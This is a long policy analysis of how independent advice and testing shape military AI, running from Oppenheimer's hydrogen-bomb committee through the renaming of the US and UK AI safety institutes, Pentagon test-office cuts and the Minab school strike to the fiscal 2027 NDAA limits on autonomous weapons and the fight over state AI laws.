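They objected mainly to the weapon's size. Once a hydrogen bomb ignites, its designer can make the explosion larger by adding more deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, so the only practical limit is what an aircraft or ship can carry. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that using such a bomb would mean deciding "to slaughter a vast number of civilians". They expected an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from building its own. If the Soviet Union ever used one, they thought, retaliation with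 the large American stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective" to retaliation with a hydrogen bomb. They also hoped American restraint would set an example and put some limit on how destructive war could become.

The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate opinion. They called the hydrogen bomb "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries would probably be able to detect a test from a distance. The 1963 test ban also relied on detecting tests from a distance.

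Oppenheimer's critics and defenders have argued about whether he opposed the weapon or only a rushed programme. The committee's majority had written that "a super bomb should never be produced". Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that, when questioned in 1954, he said the committee had told the commission that its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. But he agreed that the majority's text opposed the programme itself.

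### The replies and Truman's decision

The Joint Chiefs replied in January 1950 that renouncing the hydrogen bomb would be "foolhardy altruism", since it would weaken the United States without binding the Soviet Union. They also rejected the moral argument, because they thought it folly to argue in wartime whether one weapon was more immoral than another.

Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to President Truman that catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the hydrogen bomb first. He saw no moral difference between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. The majority of the General Advisory Committee had already partly answered this point by arguing that the bomb's only purpose was to destroy a vast area at once, which made civilian deaths certain.

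The physicist Edward Teller had wanted to build a hydrogen bomb since the war. In 1945 he wrote to Fermi that if the weapon was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that opponents could only delay it by some years. He thought international control would be more stable if governments knew how dangerous the competition could become. In the autumn of 1949 he urged scientists and officials to support a large programme.

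Three of the Atomic Energy Commission's five members opposed the programme. The commission sent the question to Truman in a memorandum, reprinted in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, in which it acknowledged that it could not finally settle the matter. Truman asked the secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, to advise him. By Lilienthal's account, their meeting with Truman on 31 January 1950 lasted only a few minutes, and Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon. When told that they could, he decided to go ahead, and he announced the same day that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue.

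Truman, an elected president, had therefore heard both sides before he overruled the scientists. That is how the system is supposed to work if outside advice is not binding. But he made the decision largely in secret. The committee had asked the government to release enough information for a public statement of policy, and the public learned the committee's detailed reasoning only in 1974.

### Who was right about the Super?

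The United States exploded its first full hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a full two-stage weapon in November 1955. The committee's majority had underestimated the Soviets, thinking it "by no means certain" that they would succeed within ten years.

Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, nevertheless argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the committee's advice was basically correct. He thought the United States could have waited for evidence of Soviet progress and still caught up before the delay became dangerous. In November 1952 the United States also tested an ordinary atomic bomb of about 500 kilotons, which was more powerful than the Soviet device of 1953. Atomic bombs of that size could have destroyed any Soviet city, so the United States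 did not need the Super to retaliate.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb and later became a dissident, gave the strongest evidence against the committee's hopes. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have continued its programme in any case, and would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. This confirms the committee's prediction that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, but it suggests that setting an example would have achieved nothing while Stalin was alive.

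York's and Sakharov's arguments are compatible. The United States could probably have delayed without losing its ability to retaliate, but the delay would probably not have stopped the Soviet Union. Fermi and Rabi's proposal is harder to judge because Washington never offered Moscow the pledge. Stalin died in March 1953, before either country had a stockpile of these weapons, and his successors might have been more willing to agree to a test ban.

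In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, ending his work as an adviser, after a hearing at which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was among the charges. The government voided that decision in 2022 because the process had been flawed. Oppenheimer had died 55 years earlier, and other scientists had long since seen that disagreeing with the government could end an adviser's career.

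### From safety institutes to security institutes

Oppenheimer's committee was established by law, and its members could see secret information. The American and British AI safety institutes had a weaker position. Their governments created them in November 2023 to study the risks of advanced models, but gave them no power to stop a company or a ministry from using a model. The institutes could test models before release only if the developers cooperated.

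Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at a security conference in Munich in February 2025. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute set up a team on criminal misuse with the interior ministry and planned to work with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

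The institute kept researching AI that escapes human control, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. So for people who worry mainly about the most powerful systems, less changed than the new name suggests. The name understates the change for those who worry that AI will treat people unfairly, because the government had told the institute to make that a lower priority.

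The American change went further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would still test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, under voluntary agreements with companies. Its new duties included assessing foreign AI systems, checking them for hidden ways of controlling them, and opposing foreign regulation that the government considered burdensome to American companies.

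These duties can conflict, because a body that promotes an industry abroad may find it awkward to publish bad news about that industry's products. But a technical centre that understands what foreign models can do would be useful in negotiating limits on them. The centre's first major evaluation under its new name, in September 2025, found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. That finding may well be correct, but outsiders would have more reason to trust it if the centre were equally free to criticise American companies.

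Both governments kept the research that security agencies could use and cut or played down much of the rest, though neither case shows generals forcing a civilian institute to stop its work. This protects research on catastrophic weapons, which many safety researchers consider the most urgent work, but it leaves fewer officials to study how a government's own AI might harm the people that government watches or fights.

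### Paris, Delhi and the scientists' report

The same month that Kyle renamed the British institute, the United States and Britain refused to sign the statement from an AI summit in Paris. About 60 countries signed it, including China, France and India. The statement called for inclusive, sustainable, safe and trustworthy AI but was not legally binding.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for different reasons. In his Paris speech, JD Vance attacked excessive regulation and said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The British government said it agreed with much of the statement, but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security. Several safety advocates also found the text weak. Britain's refusal is therefore poor evidence that its security agencies opposed limits, and the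 American refusal points more to general hostility to regulation than to military pressure.

The United States later declined to back the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, although it had supported the first. Governments commissioned the report, a review of research by more than 100 experts, at the first AI summit, in Britain in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who leads the review, confirmed the US decision. The report does not recommend particular policies, so endorsing it would not have committed the United States to any limit. The refusal meant that the country where most leading models are built was no longer among those that accepted a common account of the risks.

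At the Delhi summit later that February, the United States did join more than 80 countries in endorsing a declaration that encouraged voluntary cooperation on secure and trustworthy AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The two positions are consistent if the administration mainly objects to an international authority over American AI, which the declaration did not create. They also suggest that even sound advice from an international body will have little influence on the administration.

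### Ten AI projects at the Pentagon

The armed forces also have their own advisers, who are supposed to ask hard questions about a system before it reaches the troops. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined how well this works for AI in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. The report looked at the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" programme, which is meant to make systems safe and trustworthy and so speed up their adoption.

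The programme has six basic tenets, which cover matters such as governance, troops' trust in the technology and a trained workforce. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including all five of its military services, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included software that recognises targets and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

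| Question about the project | Answers from ten respondents |
|---|---|
| Had the office identified operational risks? | Six had, four had not |
| Did any of the project's requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said that none did |
| Would someone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Had the organisation set up oversight bodies in its guidance? | Nine had done so or begun to |

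The six offices that had identified risks may be the more careful ones, because a team has to look for risks to find them. The other four may have had simple projects, or they may not have looked. A project whose requirements match none of the tenets could still be well tested under other rules. Not knowing whether anyone will monitor a system is harder to excuse, particularly if the system will choose targets or act without asking for approval each time.

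Ten projects are too few to support a percentage for the whole Pentagon, as GAO warned. The department had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, which it did not claim to have done, four in ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 12 and 74 per cent. The survey can show that these gaps exist in some projects, but not that they are typical or that any of the ten systems was dangerous.

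GAO's review also cannot measure the effect of Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, because GAO sent out its questions between June and August 2025. Some of the neglect began before Trump returned to office. The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not meet again until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, some of it also on safety, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort to manage AI risks.

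The evidence about staffing is stronger because it counts the whole office, not a sample. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for Responsible AI, including an ethicist. Only three were filled in February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan, 29 were unfinished in April 2026. Three people cannot closely follow 378 projects, although the plan leaves most of the work to the individual services.

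A full staff would not solve every problem. The Marine Corps reported that the Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems, where the most sensitive projects run. The Air Force complained that companies' proprietary models came with too little information about their data and algorithms. The government therefore still needs its suppliers to disclose more, even though it wants fewer restrictions from them.

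The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. Its agreement makes it hard to argue that the posts were unnecessary.

### The Pentagon's test office

A larger and older body, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the testing of weapons of every kind. Congress created it in 1983, after rifles had jammed in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York had failed embarrassingly in trials. In an operational test, ordinary troops use a weapon in realistic conditions. The office approves the plans for these tests and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress, so the people selling or managing a weapon do not have the final say on whether it works.

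On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts. The changes since then are as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 in May 2025 | 30 in June 2025, 45 by January 2026 |
| Weapons programmes overseen | 265 in fiscal year 2024 | 173 in fiscal year 2025 |
| Operational testing budget | $336 million enacted for 2026 | $112 million requested for 2027 |
| All military research, development and testing | $210 billion for 2026 | $344 billion requested for 2027 |

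Hegseth argued that an internal review had found "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics*. He expected to save $300 million a year. In November 2025 he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

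Acquisition risk is the chance that a purchase goes wrong. He counted delay as an operational risk, as he later did with AI projects, but a weapon that fails in combat is also an operational risk. Operational tests exist to find such failures, so cutting the people who oversee those tests could increase both acquisition risk and operational risk.

The strongest argument for a smaller office is that the central office may repeat work, since the services run most trials themselves and pay for many of them from other accounts. Traditional tests also often come late, when a design is expensive to change. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers earlier and test in repeated short rounds, which would suit software that changes every month. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part. However, faster testing needs skilled testers throughout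 a project, and the office lost many of its own.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Before the cuts, the office had about two programmes for every authorised civilian post. It now has 45 posts and almost four programmes for each, and some staff cover types of weapon they know little about. They told GAO that this increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. The staff had lost colleagues and might have exaggerated the risk, but they also knew the work best. GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts.

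The fall from 265 programmes to 173 was not entirely due to lost staff, because some programmes had finished testing, others had been cancelled or merged, and the office decided that some no longer needed its attention. More worryingly, in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects on a fast-track route for buying weapons, which skips many of the usual steps. Its staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid tests that the law requires for larger programmes. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate that had dealt with emerging technologies, although the office's cyber unit recovered most of its posts. Military AI is likely to arrive through fast-track projects and software updates, so the office could easily miss it.

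The proposed budget would make recovery harder. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) requests two-thirds less for operational testing in 2027 than Congress provided for 2026, and gives no explanation. The department also wants to spend far more on developing weapons. With both changes, the testing account's share of the research and testing budget would fall from about 0.16% to 0.03%. Hegseth's promised saving of $300 million is hard to reconcile with the size of the account, which spent only $349 million in 2025. He may have counted savings in the weapons programmes, but Democratic lawmakers were still asking in August 2026 who had made the estimate.

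Congress has already resisted the cuts to the Pentagon's test office once. For 2026 it provided about $18 million more for testing than the White House had requested, and warned of the need to prevent "catastrophic failure", according to Capaccio in *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth*. Ken Calvert, the Republican who chaired the House panel on defence spending, called Hegseth's decision "surprising". Lawmakers asked for a report on the cuts' effects within 60 days of the spending bill becoming law, but the Pentagon had not delivered it by May 2026.

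The public can also see less of the office's work. By the end of July 2026, the Pentagon had removed the unclassified annual test reports from its website, according to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the department defended the cuts to the office as a way to save money, but taking down existing reports saves very little. Security could be another reason, since a published weakness may help an enemy, but Congress had long received unclassified versions written to avoid that problem.

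### AI and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a strike hit a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base, in a building that had once belonged to the base.

The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers had apparently prepared the target using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still treated the school as part of the base. The US military has separately confirmed that it used AI tools to sort through data during the campaign, and its regional commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said people made the final decisions about what to strike.

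The public evidence in March did not settle whether AI selected the school. Officials who spoke to the newspaper thought human error was a more likely cause than a fault in new technology. Critics suspected that software had proposed or prioritised the target, and Democrats in Congress asked Hegseth whether it had. Answering that would require records of who or what put the building on the target list, when anyone last checked it, and what the officer who approved the strike saw.

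AI could have contributed without making the original mistake. The American military said it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If one target record in a thousand wrongly described a school as a military building, we would expect about one such error in a campaign of that size. Software that helps officers prepare more targets a day leaves less time to check each one, unless commanders add staff. The same kind of software could also compare old records with new satellite images and flag a playground that was not there before.

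If outdated data caused the strike, testing the AI model on its own would not have found the problem, because the model could have read an outdated record correctly. Testers would have to examine the whole process, including the age of its data and how much time people have to object. The three uncertain answers about monitoring in GAO's survey are therefore important despite being few, because data that were correct when a system entered service can become wrong later.

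### Would the military test anyway?

Armed forces have strong reasons to want reliable AI, whatever outsiders tell them. A faulty weapon can kill people on its own side. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members. Both batteries relied heavily on automation that had misidentified the aircraft as threats. Troops who have seen such an accident may switch off even an advanced system. In its 2022 plan for Responsible AI, the Pentagon argued that trust would help it adopt AI faster.

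That interest makes it unlikely that the Pentagon will stop testing. The offices that buy weapons still need to know whether the weapons work, and commanders have good reason to complain if they do not. The same interest also gives outside advisers a better argument than ethics alone. An officer who thinks a company has no right to restrict military operations may still welcome its warning that a model invents facts.

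But an armed service may want a working weapon while the office that built it wants to hide its faults. Before the Second World War, the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance did little live testing of its new Mark 14 torpedo, partly because each one was expensive. When submarine captains reported that the torpedoes were missing or failing to explode, the bureau often blamed the crews. In June 1942 Admiral Charles Lockwood had submarines fire torpedoes into a fishing net off Australia, which showed that they ran about three metres too deep. The Navy did not fix all the main faults until late 1943.

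An independent test office is a remedy for that problem, and it matters more when the Pentagon ranks projects partly by speed. The military also has the least interest in reliability when a mistake harms someone else. A commander quickly notices a drone that crashes, but may never learn that software put an innocent person on a watch list. Civilian deaths can damage a campaign and a commander's career, as the reaction to Minab showed, but investigators often discover the cause only after the strike. To catch those errors, an army needs testers who look for harm to outsiders as well as mission failure, and who can report it to someone other than the commander who wants the system.

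## Congress: the arguments made and the limits that survived

Only an act of Congress can create a rule on military AI that the Pentagon cannot rewrite on its own. After the Anthropic dispute, several senators drafted such rules. Their best chance of passing them was through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), because Congress has passed that bill every year for more than six decades, while most other bills never get a vote.

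### How a limit becomes law

A limit on military AI usually goes through five steps:

1. *Stand-alone bill.* A member introduces a proposal. It will probably go no further in that form, but others can borrow its wording.
2. *Committee text.* The armed services committee of each chamber writes its own NDAA. The House committee debates in public and the Senate committee mostly in private. The Pentagon sends both of them proposals and comments.
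3. *Floor vote.* Each chamber can debate and amend its committee's bill. The White House usually publishes a statement listing the provisions it opposes, sometimes with a veto threat.
4. *Compromise.* The chairs and senior minority members of the two committees merge the versions in private. The Pentagon writes to them about provisions it dislikes, in what congressional staff call "heartburn" letters.
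5. *Signature.* Both chambers vote on the merged text, normally without amendments, and the president signs or vetoes it. Presidents often sign while declaring that they consider some provisions unconstitutional.

Military objections probably have the most effect while the committees are drafting and their leaders are negotiating. A provision can disappear at either point without anyone voting against it. The explanatory statement that accompanies the final text lists many provisions the negotiators left out, but often gives no reason.

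The act for fiscal 2026 shows the kind of AI provisions that Congress tends to pass. LawAI, a legal research institute, highlights five: the steering committee on advanced AI, the framework for assessing models, the rule on waivers for autonomous weapons, isolated "sandboxes" for trying out AI, and security requirements for AI systems the Pentagon buys. None of the five bars the Pentagon from using AI for a particular purpose.

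A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons has taken longer. Senator Ed Markey and three House members, including the Republican Ken Buck, proposed one in 2023. Buck accepted that AI had proper military uses, but called using it to launch nuclear weapons without human control "reckless, dangerous". Their bill never became law, though in December 2024 Congress adopted a declaration of policy, which is weaker than a prohibition. A full ban reached a committee's defence bill only in June 2026, although hardly anyone in Washington had argued that AI should launch nuclear weapons.

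### The senators' bills

Most of the proposals in 2026 came from Democrats. Elissa Slotkin's bill covered the two uses Anthropic had refused to allow, killing without human authorisation and mass surveillance of Americans, as well as nuclear launch. Kirsten Gillibrand's, introduced on 2 June, would also stop the military from using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. Mark Kelly worked with Representative Suhas Subramanyam on a bill about human responsibility for the use of force. Adam Schiff introduced his HALO Act on 8 June. On the same day Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on the Senate's defence spending and armed services panels, introduced the bill that the armed services committee largely adopted.

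The bills define autonomous weapons differently. Schiff's covers a weapon system that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human involvement, according to the text on GovInfo, the government's publishing site. Another Senate bill, S. 4656, also on GovInfo, covers one that can "select and engage" targets, as Directive 3000.09 does.

Using "or" instead of "and" in the definition could bring many more weapons under the law. Read literally, Schiff's definition would cover a missile that homes in on a tank a soldier has chosen, because it engages the target on its own. Armies have used such missiles for decades. The definition could also cover software that only identifies targets, if that software counts as part of a weapon system. CSIS favours covering target-selection software, but an officer could fairly object to a definition that treats an old anti-tank missile and a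 target-finding program alike. Exceptions elsewhere in a bill can address that objection, so the definition alone does not determine how strict the bill is.

The bills differed more clearly on domestic surveillance. Arms Control Today found the Coons–Reed text less specific on this than the other Democratic proposals. The detail matters because government lawyers could read a ban on "mass surveillance" as excluding purchased data unless the text names such data.

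Waivers can undo a limit in any of these bills. If a statute copied both the senior review in Directive 3000.09 and its waiver for urgent need, the Pentagon could still field a weapon without the review, though it could no longer abolish the review by memo. A stricter law would make the waiver expire after a few months or require the president to approve it.

### What the Senate committee adopted

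The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its bill on 10 June. According to Arms Control Today, the Republican majority accepted the Coons–Reed language into the base text, the draft from which the committee works, together with large parts of the Kelly–Subramanyam bill. The main changes would be these:

| Subject | Existing rule | Committee text of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels" but does not define them | The same phrase in law, with a list of what a system must allow |
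| Control | The directive asks for weapons that stop or seek instructions outside their limits | Human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safes that allow manual control |
| Records | Reports to Congress on approvals and waivers | Records of the data and logic behind target selection; a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Senior review | Pentagon policy | Required by law, with criteria for testing |
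| Nuclear launch | A declaration of policy from 2024 | A ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate |

The committee therefore turned much of the Pentagon's policy into law and explained what the policy's vaguest phrase requires. Kelly had added the requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, say its purpose is to keep authority over lethal force with humans. It also addresses who is answerable after an accident, such as a program picking the wrong building.

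The record-keeping requirement may prove the most useful. The records the committee wants could show whether AI had chosen a target such as the school in Minab, if the law covers software that recommends targets to an officer as well as weapons that attack on their own. A central file of near misses would help the armed services learn from one another's mistakes, as airlines do, but only if units reported honestly. A unit whose commander wants to keep a system has a reason not to report its near misses.

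The strongest military objection concerns jamming. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators, which is one reason for building drones that can finish an attack alone. If the law required that an operator be able to take over at any moment, these drones would be illegal where they are most useful. If the law instead accepted a fail-safe that aborts the attack when the link fails, an enemy could defeat the drone by jamming it. The committee could meet this objection by requiring supervision at launch and strict limits on where and for how long the drone may attack. Commanders would then know what they had authorised, even if they could not call the drone back.

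The committee also wanted more autonomous weapons. It urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and supported a new robotics and autonomous systems command. According to Arms Control Today, the committee wanted to mandate the command, while the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary says the bill permits it. This support for autonomous weapons may have made the limits easier for Republicans to accept. General irritation with the Pentagon may also have helped. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement over the Iran war and the dismissal of senior officers.

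### What the committee left weaker

The nuclear ban covers the decision to launch but not the information used to make it. Software could still choose targets for nuclear weapons, which Gillibrand's bill would have forbidden, or produce the warning that enemy missiles were on their way. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. A president with minutes to decide might not disregard a warning from a computer that was usually right. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy had promised human involvement both in actions that inform a launch decision and in those that carry it out. The committee's ban is narrower than that policy, though it would be much harder to cancel.

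The bill would require the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure that the covered systems work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", but the office lacks the resources to do this after Hegseth's cuts. An understaffed office might approve systems after a brief look or delay good ones for months. Either outcome would help those who argue that testing is useless or slow.

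Systems would also have to comply with policy that the Pentagon itself writes, and Pentagon officials would still judge what "appropriate" means in a particular case. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) welcomes the senators' efforts but sees important gaps in the protection of civilians.

### How the House bill differed

The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill late on 4 June, after heated debates about the Iran war, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). In its promotional summary, *FY27 NDAA*, the committee promises that the bill will reduce "needless regulations", speed up autonomous systems and carry out dozens of the president's orders and proposals.

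According to a House Armed Services Committee document, the AI provisions drafted by one of its subcommittees include a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models and an update of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. A better policy could make weapons safer, but the Pentagon could change it again. NSPM-11 had just assigned Hegseth the same update. On this point, then, the House subcommittee and the White House both left the rules to the Pentagon, while the Senate committee wanted to write them into law.

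Congress passes an NDAA every year, so it can correct a mistake in this field faster than in most others. That weakens the case for preferring a policy to a statute, though a House member could reasonably argue that the technology changes every few months and a mistaken definition could stay in force for years.

The full House passed its bill on 22 July. The next day, according to BillTrack50, the Senate withdrew a motion to begin debate on its own bill. The Senate's negotiators therefore had a text that only their committee had approved. Senators outside the committee had not voted on any of the AI limits, so none had to defend a vote against them. The text's weak position also made its provisions easier to trade away.

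Lawmakers kept proposing additions during the negotiations. In October a bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill on the commercial AI models the Pentagon already uses. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the bill would order the defence secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. In the same month the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, called for strong safeguards in the final NDAA in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

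### The compromise of 8 December

The leaders of the Senate committee, Roger Wicker and Jack Reed, published the negotiated text on 8 December. The announcement by the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) does not mention AI. Both chambers still had to approve the text, and the president had to sign it.

The first two titles of the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) cover buying weapons and researching and testing them. Several sections bear on AI or on independent advice. The right-hand column shows which ones have a counterpart in the same two titles of the Senate committee's bill, as reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026):

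| Compromise section | Subject | Senate counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 113 | Standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones | None |
| 212 | Deputy directors of the operational test office; availability of its annual reports | None |
| 213 | A basis in law for the Pentagon's Science, Technology, and Innovation Board | Section 221 |
| 217 | A test and evaluation repository, and regional test hubs | None |
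| 218 | An alternative testing route for some programmes | Section 211 |
| 223 | The advisory role of JASON, a group of independent scientists | Section 213 |
| 226 | Requirements for autonomy in unmanned ships | None |
| 234 | A trial of automated data-security tools for AI systems | None |

These sections would do more to strengthen the institutions around military AI than to restrict its use. Section 212 concerns the annual test reports, which the Pentagon had removed from its website. Section 213 would prevent an advisory board from being abolished by memo, although the defence secretary could still ignore its advice. JASON's place in the law also matters because the group, which has advised the government since 1960, nearly lost its Pentagon contract in 2019. Section 226 shows that Congress can also require autonomy.

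Two sections in the research title of the Senate committee's bill would have limited travel money for Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who chairs the Barrier Removal Board. Congress often withholds travel money to pressure officials into handing over documents. The research title of the compromise contains neither section.

The Senate committee put its limits on autonomous weapons and nuclear launch outside the first two titles of its bill. Their absence from the first two titles of the compromise therefore does not show whether the negotiators kept or dropped them.

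Small changes in wording would determine how much of those limits survived. The committee wrote that the Pentagon must "ensure" human judgment, but replacing that requirement with a "sense of Congress" would make it nonbinding. A new waiver could reduce a ban to a reporting requirement. If the negotiators deleted the word "logic" from the rule on target records, investigators might learn which data a system used but not why it selected a building as a target. A sunset clause would end the protection on a fixed date, as Congress has done with its steering committee on advanced AI.

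### The fight over state AI laws

Congress separately weighed the race argument in a dispute over state AI laws, in which the Pentagon was not the main participant. In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to their tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The House passed the bill by one vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause and opposed it because "we have no idea what AI will be capable of" in ten years.

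In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure so that it could stay in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority. He argued that America would beat China by innovating faster, and that European-style rules would hold America back. Supporters also had a good argument unrelated to China. A small company needs more lawyers to follow fifty different laws than to follow one, and a strict rule in California can affect a model sold everywhere.

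Seventeen Republican governors and a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general opposed the plan. Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. Her state, Tennessee, protects musicians against AI copies of their voices, and she said that until Congress passed its own protections, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called a ten-year moratorium too blunt an instrument.

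On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium. Fewer senators opposed the moratorium than the margin suggests, because Cruz and other supporters of it voted for removal once they had lost. Still, the race argument was not enough to keep a majority for the moratorium, even though most members of Congress accepted that competition with China was serious.

The moratorium failed partly because its supporters did not show which state laws were slowing the country down. A law against fake pornographic images has no obvious effect on a contest with China. The case for a single standard was stronger for laws on the most advanced models, but the moratorium would have blocked those laws without putting a federal rule in their place. The opponents also included governors and prosecutors who had state laws to defend. People whom a faulty targeting system might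 harm, many of them foreigners, have no comparable representatives in Congress.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to override state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). President Trump called on Congress to put a national standard in the defence bill or pass it separately, and warned that otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race". The defence bill was an attractive place to attach other legislation because it was almost certain to pass. The compromise for fiscal 2027, for example, carries a water projects act and a forestry act. But negotiators left the override out of the 2026 bill, despite Trump's support, after what MeriTalk called strong bipartisan resistance.

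Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it considered burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the companies still lacked the certainty they had wanted from Congress.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The proposed override had been cut from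 ten years to three, and its sponsors now offered something in return, which suggests that the warning about China had not been enough by itself.

State laws do not control how the Pentagon uses AI. The dispute shows that politicians can use a national security argument to defend commercial freedom without being asked by the military, and that legislators can reject such an argument when they see definite harm at home and hear from organised opponents.

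### What lobbying records and polls can show

Companies that lobby Congress must report every three months how much they spent and which bills they discussed. They need not report which side they took or how much they spent on each bill. A contractor that lists the NDAA may have asked for a shipyard contract, a weaker rule on autonomous weapons, or both. The Pentagon's own staff do not register as lobbyists when they brief a committee, so the most direct military pressure does not appear in these records.

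Public letters are more informative because they state a position. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (October 2026) went to the four people who would lead the negotiations: Wicker, Reed, Mike Rogers and Adam Smith. Comparing such a letter with the final text shows whether a group got what it asked for, but not whether the letter was the reason, since the negotiators may already have agreed with the group.

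Campaign money poses the same problem. Suppose members who oppose an AI limit receive twice as much from defence companies as members who support it. The money may have changed their votes, or the companies may have given it to members who already agreed with them. Members with arms factories in their districts have another reason to vote as the companies would like. In 2003 Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In three cases out of four, the money had no statistically significant effect or appeared to move votes against the donors' wishes.

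There is better evidence that money buys access. In 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reported an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told some offices that the attendees were campaign donors and others only that they were constituents. Members of Congress and their senior staff were three to four times as likely to attend when they expected donors. Access does not guarantee a vote, but it may matter a great deal in a private negotiation over a few words.

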